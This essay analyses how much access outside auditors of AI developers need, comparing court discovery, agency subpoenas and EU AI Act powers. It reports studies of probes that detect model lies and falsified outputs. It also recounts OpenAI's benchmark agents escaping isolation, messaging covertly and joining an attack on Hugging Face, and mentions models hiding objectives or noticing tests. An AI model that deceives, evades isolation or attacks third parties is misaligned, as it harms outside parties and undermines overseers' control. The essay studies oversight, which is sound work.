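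The remaining burdens fall partly on people outside the company. Users bear the privacy risk when an auditor reads conversation logs. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that auditors have secrets too. If a developer can watch what an evaluator does, outsiders have less reason to trust the evaluator's independence or its results. The discovery rule would miss this loss of trust, since it covers mainly the burden on the producing party.

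Safeguards thus reduce exposure more than other burdens, partly by creating more staff work. In the Gemini pilot, Google's own services signed and verified the report that the enclave was running the approved code, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model was small enough to run on a single chip, but the largest models need encrypted clusters of machines, which the project names as its next step. Enclaves also do not shorten interviews with engineers or reduce the number of queries a test requires.

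### Three audits with varying access

The benefit of an audit is harder to measure than its cost, but researchers can at least measure how accurate an auditor is with different resources. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for rigorous audits, partly because some rare failures are hard to find by sending inputs and reading outputs. Goyal and colleagues then investigated empirically how much model access, data and computing power an auditor needs for a given task.

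In their experiments, the researchers used a probe as the auditor, which is a small neural network trained to answer the audit question about another model. They varied the number of queries the probe could draw on, its size (their measure of the auditor's computing power) and how much of the audited model it could access. The lowest level of access included only the model's output. The next level added its raw scores or word probabilities, and further levels added its hidden layers, the stages of internal computation, working back from the output toward the input. The researchers trained a probe 64 times for each combination of these settings.

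| | Fairness gap | Falsified responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe has to decide | How far apart a model's average predictions are for two groups | Whether the developer reported the model's response to this query or to a different one | Whether a model's reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
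| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

Access to the model's internals barely improved estimates of the fairness gap, which runs from 0 to 1. More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so it can be calculated from outputs alone.

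Diminishing returns are easy to calculate when an auditor compares how often a hiring tool accepts men and women. If the true acceptance rate is about half for both, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points with 50 applications from each group and about one point with 5,000 from each. The auditor has to send a hundred times as many applications to make the error ten times smaller, and at some point a developer can reasonably say that the next batch is not worth it.

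Falsified responses gave almost the opposite result. To falsify a response, a dishonest developer runs the model on a different input and reports the output as the answer to the auditor's query. The experimenters chose the substitute input to flip the model's decision while keeping its apparent confidence about the same.

The measure of success was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen falsified response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect. With outputs alone, the probes scored about 0.50 however much data or computing power they had, because a bare yes or no has no trace of the input that produced it. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added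 almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, presumably because it retained information about the input that later layers had lost. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

Those gains add up to an average of only about 0.69, although the average includes the smallest probes and datasets. Besides access to internals, another defense against this kind of cheating is to run the auditor's queries in an enclave on code both sides have approved, so that the developer cannot substitute another input. This works only if the approved code includes everything that handles the query, which the Gemini pilot did not achieve.

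### Catching language models in a lie

The lie-detection task used transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gets wrong a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe sees the question and the reply but not the instructions. The average AUROC figures in Goyal and colleagues imply the following comparison, in which the top left entry comes from subtracting their reported gain of about 0.17:

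| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Seeing one hidden layer increases the share of pairs in which a lie looks more suspicious than an honest reply. The increase is about 0.19 for an auditor with 100 transcripts and 0.08 for one with 3,000, so an auditor with many transcripts has a weaker case for this sensitive access than one with few. The smaller increase, from 0.90 to 0.98, still supports access because it reduces the share of pairs in which the honest reply looks more suspicious from 10 percent to 2 percent.

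On average, nearly all of the gain came from the hidden layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A developer could use this result to offer one layer and refuse the rest. But the gain varied widely between models. Probes given only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. Adding deeper layers also kept improving the score on Mistral, so a fixed rule about how many layers an auditor may see could allow more access than needed for one model and too little for another.

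The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. In one new setting, a model denied knowing an answer after the user stated a harmful purpose. In another, it chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. In a third, it contradicted its established description of itself. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kinds of lies used in training to 0.67 on the new kinds. In the second setting, the AUROC was close to chance for both Llama and Mistral.

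More evidence sometimes made the probes perform worse. Additional transcripts slightly lowered performance on new lies for probes with access to hidden layers, and in the setting with changed answers, the probes did best with word probabilities and no hidden layers. The likely reason is overfitting: a probe with access to a model's internals may learn to recognize the effects of an instruction to lie, which would not help with a model that lies for some other reason.

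This weakens the case for white-box access only when it is used to run probes. A probe detects the pattern it was trained on, while a human investigator can follow up on a surprise. In an earlier experiment mentioned in the paper, teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, and a team restricted to ordinary queries did not. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, because models can often tell when they are being tested. That seems right when the concern is concealment, but this evidence suggests the auditor would also need time and freedom to investigate.

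### What the measurements add to the test

These experiments are most useful for applying the part of the discovery rule that bars a demand when a less burdensome source would supply the same information. If two packages of access make the auditor equally accurate, the auditor should take the one that exposes less. When a developer offers more queries in place of access to a model's internals and the auditor refuses, there is now at least a method for checking who is right, where before each side could only assert it. More queries would probably be enough for a fairness audit, but not for detecting falsified responses.

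A practical drawback of the method is that somebody has to run the experiment with full access and known answers before anyone can say how much access is enough. Goyal and colleagues intend it for researchers in controlled conditions, who would pass on general lessons to auditors. They acknowledge that three tasks are too few to represent audits in general. Two of the tasks used classifiers with five inputs, and the third used labeled transcripts from a benchmark. The scores may also be too high, because the paper's charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data and a real auditor could not identify that run, or too low, because a better method than these probes might achieve more with the same access.

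The measurements also don't show whether greater accuracy justifies the burden of achieving it. There is no obvious way to weigh an increase in AUROC from 0.92 to 0.98 against two weeks of an engineer's time or a small chance of leaking a trade secret. The increase may matter a great deal if the lies concern sabotage and very little if they concern trivia. Somebody still has to judge how important the issue is, and in many of the most serious cases there are no labeled examples of the failure from which to draw a curve.

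### Training small models instead of demanding the large one

Sometimes an auditor can do without the contested model almost entirely. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) examine such a case in US employment law in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*. A plaintiff can challenge a hiring practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. If the employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, the plaintiff must prove that a less discriminatory alternative would have served that need about as well. For an AI screening tool, this seems to require the plaintiff to train a rival model as good as the employer's, which few plaintiffs could afford.

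The paper addresses whether such a model exists instead of how to build one. Every possible model can be plotted by its prediction error and its fairness gap. The Pareto frontier, along one edge of this plot, is the set of models that cannot be made fairer without becoming less accurate. No better alternative exists if the employer's tool is on the frontier, but if the tool is far from it, there are many, and the employer could probably have found one without much trouble.

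Tracing the frontier for large models directly would mean training many of them, which would cost even more than building one rival. The main result is a formula for an upper bound on the frontier, based on a model's size and the amount of data used to train it. A plaintiff can fit the formula to as few as seven small models and then extrapolate to the size of the contested one. The employer or its vendor would have to supply a small sample of the training data and estimates of the model's size and how much data it was trained on. The plaintiff also needs test data, which both sides should already have from earlier in the case.

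This greatly reduces what the plaintiff has to demand, and it removes most of the trade-secret objection, because the frontier reveals nothing specific to the employer's model. The plaintiff has to do the computing instead, though seven small models need much less of it than a large one. A plaintiff facing the Catch-22 over access could also use an initial estimate to justify a request for more access.

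The evidence is still thin for use in court. The formula covers one measure of fairness and one measure of error, and the experiments used small models and synthetic data. The formula held up in simulations that broke some of its assumptions, which is encouraging, but actual screening tools may process essays and video interviews. A judge would want to see the extrapolation succeed on such a tool before treating it as proof. The method also works only because the law already defines what to look for and a statistician can measure it, so an auditor who suspects that a model hides its abilities has no comparable curve to fit.

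### From finding to response

An accurate finding prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Evidence in a lawsuit leads fairly directly to action because it goes to a judge or jury that has to reach a decision, whereas a developer may be free to do nothing about an audit's findings.

The best evidence on how often developers respond to third-party evaluations is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Casper and three colleagues. It covers 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. The researchers classed 179 of the 211 as significant risks, and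 for 154 of those (86 percent) they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86 percent of serious findings that had no recorded response. A response counted only if the company publicly described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A developer that quietly fixed a problem would be counted as not responding. For example, AVERI's report to Google from its pilot audit is confidential, so if Google changes Gemini because of it, nobody outside will be able to trace the change to the audit. Some findings may also have been wrong or not worth fixing.

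The study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented form, but only one case involved binding action. Secrecy probably affects the count of binding actions less, because governments usually have to publish binding measures.

In a proportionality test, an audit's likely benefit depends partly on the chance that the developer will act on its findings. Suppose an audit has a 10 percent chance of finding a serious flaw. If the developer fixes such flaws at the documented rate of 14 percent, the audit has a 1.4 percent chance of leading to a fix. If the true rate is 50 percent because most fixes are undocumented, that chance is 5 percent, so the estimated benefit more than triples with no change in the auditor's access or skill.

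But a developer that never acts on audit results could use this calculation to argue for narrower audits. Courts face a similar problem when a producing party complains of a burden it created itself, and some reject the complaint. The sensible equivalent for audits would be to judge an audit's benefit on the assumption that the developer will respond reasonably, and to deal with any failure to respond separately.

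Several AI companies have recently promised outside evaluators much deeper access, and commentators are now asking what it will achieve. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure the results are useful. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations inside companies may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on development decisions. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. These measures would add to the burden, mostly through staff time and publicity, but would expose little more of the weights or training data.

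The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in fields such as drugs, transportation and finance, and recommends formal mechanisms for response, remediation, verification and follow-up. An audit agreement could include a simple version that requires the developer to answer each serious finding by a fixed date and to let the auditor repeat the test after any fix. For many audits, the right to retest may be more useful than access to another hidden layer, and it would be cheap to exercise because the legal agreements, questions and testing setup would already exist.

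## Who sets an audit's scope when there is no lawsuit

An auditor has a right to repeat a test after a fix only if someone grants it, and in most AI audits so far that decision has been the developer's. In a lawsuit, a plaintiff who receives too little evidence can ask a judge to order more, and an opponent who defies the order risks a fine or losing the case. An auditor can only ask again, complain in public or leave. The two sides therefore argue about scope mostly before the audit starts, and the developer can end the argument by refusing. An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows this in unusual detail, because the investigators published their terms.

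### Seven questions and six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they have to break into software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two outside organizations to investigate: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an agreement of July 29 that limited the three investigators to seven questions. The questions were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether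 the benchmark itself contributed. OpenAI requested the question about the benchmark.

METR had just published its own view of what such an investigation should cover. The agreement omitted three of METR's topics: whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behavior arose in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

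OpenAI also set the period under review, from June 26 to July 13. It explained that on June 26 a model first gained administrator access to the software the agents later misused, and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The dates suit an inquiry into the attack much better than an inquiry into why OpenAI failed to prevent it. If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI for negligence, what OpenAI knew in May would have been plainly relevant, and a judge would probably have let Hugging Face ask about it.

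The original plan allowed two days on site. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. When they pointed out the limits of this data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. On the last visit, the company supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300.

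To check whether they had received everything, the investigators then drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, but that because of gaps in individual transcripts they could read only a little over 90 percent of it. A litigant might not have been able to run this check, because courts tend to refuse "discovery on discovery", as the court in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* did.

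The investigators also could not query the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents, which OpenAI said it had encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for datasets. Because the transcripts were extremely long, the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind most of the remaining agents. They report that Sol made mistakes, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents in the transcripts, and could have misled them without their noticing.

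METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details about how it had trained the internal model. The investigators kept the right to describe the scope and terms of the work, and they state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

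### METR's defense and its critics

METR's defense rests on how OpenAI behaved after the work began. OpenAI provided more data on request, raised the limit on how fast the investigators could run its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) per minute, and made nine researchers available for detailed conversations during the crisis. Wijk and colleagues call this an excellent precedent for investigating such incidents. Without the investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what its agents were thinking. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that this account left out the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents, which a litigant could have demanded.

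Critics considered the team too small and the questions too narrow for an incident of this size, and some refused to call the report independent because OpenAI could redact it. They especially worried that OpenAI decides whether to invite the same people next time. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes the same complaint about AEF-1, an independence standard published by an association of evaluators. He argues that the standard cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing evaluators during a current evaluation, and that its check on their employment misses pending job offers.

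Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point in a footnote. They knew their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and they write that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been different without that concern.

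Personal ties are another concern. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. People in the field reply that the field has always been small and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to evaluating models.

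Money is probably a smaller problem than access. METR's *Updates* page reports commitments of around $71 million raised in six months, so METR could presumably have paid for the computing itself, but it could not have bought access to OpenAI's records. Rules that forbid evaluators from taking fees or owning shares are worth having, but they don't reduce an evaluator's dependence on the developer's permission.

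The additional access that METR cites consisted of more transcripts, computing and staff time from OpenAI. All of it went toward the seven agreed questions, and the dates stayed the same. Some of those limits were sensible, because three people could not have covered the whole incident in six days and OpenAI was still working out what had happened. But no neutral person had to decide whether the limits were reasonable, whereas in court a party that refuses a question has to give specific reasons for refusing.

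### Who controls what an auditor publishes

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes two people who said both companies were privately asking for significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to competitors. One of the people said the measures under discussion included having company staff observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

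*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that both companies held out for strict control until at least October 5, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details without seeking to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose large cuts.

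The fear of leaks has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for running public models in March and, in May, tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. But redacting a report does not protect the underlying material from theft. A developer worried about theft should ask for better security, or keep the material on its own machines, before it asks to edit the findings.

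METR's later work for Anthropic shows how much the effect of a redaction right depends on what the auditor has seen. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic block publication altogether. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed a few weeks later and estimated how much AI is speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the extent of that work.

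| | OpenAI incident | Anthropic's misalignment risks | AI research at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | August 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Main evidence | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data, surveys and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks |
| Developer's right | To redact non-public information | To veto or redact | To redact non-public information |
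| What it removed | Verbatim reasoning beyond thirty excerpts, and some training details | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most formal power over the October review but did not use it, perhaps because a light review of one document contained few secrets. It cut far more from the November assessment, which drew on much deeper access. An auditor who sees more may reach better conclusions, but outsiders are then less able to check them. Reuters quotes a person familiar with past dealings as saying that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

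METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica points out that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. That range runs from almost no acceleration to a great deal, so readers would want to see the evidence behind METR's choice of two. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could accelerate other developers. If that is accurate, publishing the evidence could worsen the risk METR was measuring, which is a better reason for secrecy than protecting a commercial advantage.

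The redactions did not prevent an unwelcome conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written under the same terms, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These rights place little burden on a developer, and without them readers would not know that anything was missing.

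Still, nobody outside the arrangement can check whether the secrecy is justified. The chair of a UK House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the report in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic wanted the redactions and also had the final word on them. In a lawsuit, a judge could have read the disputed passages in private and decided whether they should stay secret, or released them to the other side's experts under a protective order.

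Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends giving evaluators deep access and having them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions, because some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. This works well if readers can trust the evaluator's judgment. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for readers to rely on that judgment, since there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. A financial figure certified by an accountant has an agreed meaning, but two competent evaluators could read the same redacted evidence and reach different conclusions about an AI model. Her argument is strongest for novel questions, such as the pace of automated research, and weaker for simple checks, such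 as whether a company ran a test it had promised to run.

Evaluators could get better terms by bargaining together. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies. Stan mentions a contract already in use at some companies that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If most qualified evaluators insisted on a standard contract, a developer could not easily find one who would accept weaker terms. But such agreements tend to break down when a new evaluator accepts weaker terms to get the work.

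### What a US agency can demand

If Congress has given it the power, a federal agency can subpoena documents during an investigation without filing a lawsuit. If the recipient refuses, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Courts apply a test that comes mainly from two Supreme Court decisions.

In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Labor Department wanted records from newspaper publishers to find out whether they were violating federal wage-and-hour law. The publishers argued that the law did not cover them and that a court should decide that question before they handed over any records. The Supreme Court upheld the demand because Congress had authorized the investigation, the records were relevant to it, and the demand was specific and not excessive for its purpose. The agency did not have to show that the publishers had probably broken the law,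 or even that the law applied to them.

*United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) resembles an audit even more closely. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered salt producers to change some of their business practices, and it later required detailed reports on whether they were complying, without accusing them of a new violation. Justice Robert Jackson compared an agency to a grand jury, which may investigate because it suspects the law is being violated "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not." The Supreme Court held that a demand is valid if it is within the agency's authority, is not too indefinite and seeks reasonably relevant information.

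Courts also consider undue burden, but the threshold is high. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that some burden is expected and that a subpoena generally goes too far only if compliance would unduly disrupt or seriously hinder a business's normal operations. UBS got part of its search costs shifted in *Zubulake*, but a bank of that size would almost certainly have failed to defeat an agency subpoena by citing the same costs. The same demand might seriously disrupt a developer with ten employees, so a company's resources matter under the subpoena test even though they aren't a separate factor.

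The subpoena standard therefore avoids two drawbacks of borrowing from discovery. An agency can look for problems that nobody has alleged. It also doesn't need evidence of wrongdoing to start, so it largely escapes the Catch-22 of needing access to get the evidence that would justify access.

But the standard gives a developer much less protection, since no judge asks whether the benefit of the demand justifies the burden. This makes sense for an agency that answers to Congress, has no financial interest in the result and must keep what it learns confidential. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. A private auditor has none of these features, so giving every auditor the same power to demand information would be hard to defend. An agency also can't go beyond its statute. The FTC polices deceptive business practices, so it could ask for the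 evidence behind a developer's public safety claim, but it would have more trouble justifying a general inspection of a model the developer had made no claims about.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission a power that is more like an agency subpoena than like discovery. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over the documentation the Act requires it to keep, and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. If the request originates with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports enforcement of the Act, one paragraph of the article also requires that access be "necessary and proportionate" for the panel's tasks.

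Under Article 92, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate models, and these evaluations can extend to a model's weights. A provider that refuses information or access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. By contrast, OpenAI could have turned METR away and risked only damage to its reputation.

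Even without a six-factor test, the Commission's requests must be proportionate, because proportionality is a general principle of EU law that binds the Commission in everything it does. A provider can challenge a decision in the EU courts. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), a competition case, the EU's highest court annulled a demand for information from a cement company because the Commission had explained its purpose too vaguely. If the courts apply the same reasoning to AI, the Commission will have to give a more specific purpose for an evaluation than "to investigate systemic risks." However, a challenge can take years, and the provider may have retired the model by then.

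### Bills in Congress and an unpublished framework

The United States has no comparable law for frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They would lead to quite different disputes over scope:

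- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. If its regulator had subpoena power, courts would presumably apply *Morton Salt*, but it is harder to say what is relevant to an investigation when there is no standard for a developer to violate.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A developer that argued for months about access would be delaying its own product, so it would have a reason to settle quickly. The regulator would have a corresponding temptation to ask for too much.
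- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would have less need to justify each document separately, and disputes would probably shift to what they could take away or publish. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would bring more of these questions into court, where Rule 26 already applies.

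Until Congress acts, the federal approach is voluntary. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

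A separate framework, which resulted from a June executive order, governs voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. The administration decided not to publish it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that only participating companies will learn the details. The framework is expected to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release and to set terms for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. The order classifies the benchmarking of advanced cyber capabilities.

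Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor, and called it a de facto licensing regime. Semafor also reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer because they know too little about the terms.

It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them. That reasoning doesn't apply to the rules on who may demand what, how long a review can take and how a company can object. Part of the problem with keeping those rules secret is that outsiders can't judge whether they are burdensome. Much of the restraint in Rule 26 comes from publicity, because a lawyer can compare a demand with earlier rulings and tell the judge that it is excessive. A company under a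 secret framework can't know whether the government asked its competitor for half as much. Publishing the procedural terms while classifying the tests would remove most of this objection with little harm to security.

### When several auditors want the same thing

A growing number of organizations have reason to ask AI developers for information. Anthropic works with METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture and the UK's AI Security Institute, and has begun talks with several others. The European Commission can also demand information, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Many of them may want the same incident logs and engineers' time. Rule 26(b)(2)(C) limits requests that duplicate others or ignore cheaper sources, and these limits are probably the part of the discovery rule that is most useful for audits and easiest to copy.

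If two auditors ask for the same log, the developer should have to prepare it only once, but a second test may find a flaw that the first one missed. Suppose that a model has a serious flaw and that each of two auditors has a 70 percent chance of finding it. If they work independently, the chance that both miss it is only 9 percent. If the second auditor repeats the first one's tests on the same records, that chance may stay close to 30 percent. So a developer can fairly object to repeating the same test in the same way, but has a much weaker objection to a different method aimed at the same question. Repeating a test is still useful if there is reason to doubt the first auditor's independence, or if the model has changed since.

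Agency law has a partial version of this limit. In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the Supreme Court required the IRS to show, among other things, that it did not already have the information it was demanding. But that rule covers only what the agency itself has, so it doesn't help a developer when another government has the same documents and is not allowed to share them.

Secrecy is a major cause of duplication. The least burdensome source for the Commons committee would have been METR's full report, which already existed, but Anthropic would not release it. A developer is entitled to protect its secrets, but it should be able to object to an auditor's request as duplicative only if it lets that auditor see the earlier evidence, at least under a confidentiality agreement. The proposal to bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once would also cause duplication, because more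 teams would have to learn how to do the same work.

A developer could reduce the burden by keeping one indexed file of test results, incident reports and policies, which any authorized auditor could read on the developer's premises. Auditors could then request only what the file lacked. They would still need to sample the underlying records now and then, or the file would contain only what the developer wanted them to see.

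Auditors can sometimes get evidence more easily from outside the company. Hugging Face had published its own timeline of the attack, and Wijk and colleagues used it to support OpenAI's end date. A victim's records are also useful because the developer did not select them.

### A court, an agency or a panel

Someone still has to settle disagreements between the developer and the auditor over scope. A court has the clearest authority because it is independent of both sides, gives public reasons and can punish disobedience. But federal courts decide only actual legal disputes, so an auditor with no contract or statute to rely on has no case to bring. An auditor with a contract could sue for breach, but the judge would interpret the agreement instead of asking what scope would be proportionate. Courts are also slow. In the time that the publishers and OpenAI have spent arguing over what the company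 could search, a developer may replace the model being audited more than once.

An agency can hire specialists, deal with the same companies repeatedly and act before a release. Its weakness is that it usually both makes the demand and decides its scope, which a requesting party in a lawsuit never does. It may also be open to political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. An agency under such pressure might go easy on a favored company or demand too much from one that had criticized the president. All three bills would place the new regulator in the Commerce Department, so being able to appeal to a court would be especially important.

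An independent panel of three people who understand model access could probably decide in a few days whether an auditor needs the weights or just more queries. Finding three neutral people would be harder. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the independence of third-party evaluators and the state of their science, and a panel would draw on much the same small community. If the developer chose and paid the panel's members, they would depend on the developer just as auditors do now. Paying members from a fund to which all large developers contributed, and assigning them to cases by lot, would avoid the most obvious conflicts of interest.

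A panel's rulings would also need legal force. The simplest way to get it without new legislation is an arbitration clause in the audit contract, since US courts enforce arbitrators' decisions and review them only on narrow grounds. A developer could refuse to sign, so a customer, an investor or an industry accord would have to require the clause until a statute did. With a statute, the panel could make the first decision on the facts and a court could hear appeals. Federal judges already do something similar when they appoint a special master, an outside expert who manages complicated discovery and whose rulings the judge can review.

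The OpenAI investigation suggests how a panel might have worked. The investigators would have asked to extend the investigation back to May, and OpenAI would have had to state the burden of searching those records. OpenAI could hardly have claimed the episode was secret, because its own staff had described the earlier message boards at a security conference on August 5, ten days before the investigators' last visit. A panel could have ordered a small sample from May and June, had the investigators test it during that visit, and then decided whether searching the rest was worth the burden.

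## Why the weighing can fail when the harm is rare and catastrophic

Whoever decides whether an audit is worth its burden has to put some value on the harm it might prevent. This is manageable for a biased hiring tool, because people have studied such harms. It is much harder for a harm that has never happened, probably won't happen in any given year, and would be enormous if it did, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic or escaping its developer's control. The decision then depends on a value nobody knows, however carefully and honestly the decision-maker weighs the audit.

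### The expected benefit of an audit

One can write the expected benefit of an audit as

*B* = *p* × *d* × *a* × *H*

where *p* is the chance of the harm without the audit, *d* is the chance that the audit detects the problem, *a* is the chance that detection averts the harm, and *H* is the size of the harm. On a simple test of burden against benefit, the audit should go ahead if *B* is greater than its cost.

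Suppose an audit costs $5 million and has a 50 percent chance of detecting a problem that could cause $100 billion in harm. Detection has an 80 percent chance of averting the harm. If the chance of the harm is 1 in 10,000, the audit's expected benefit is $4 million, so it fails the test. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected benefit is $40 million and the audit passes easily.

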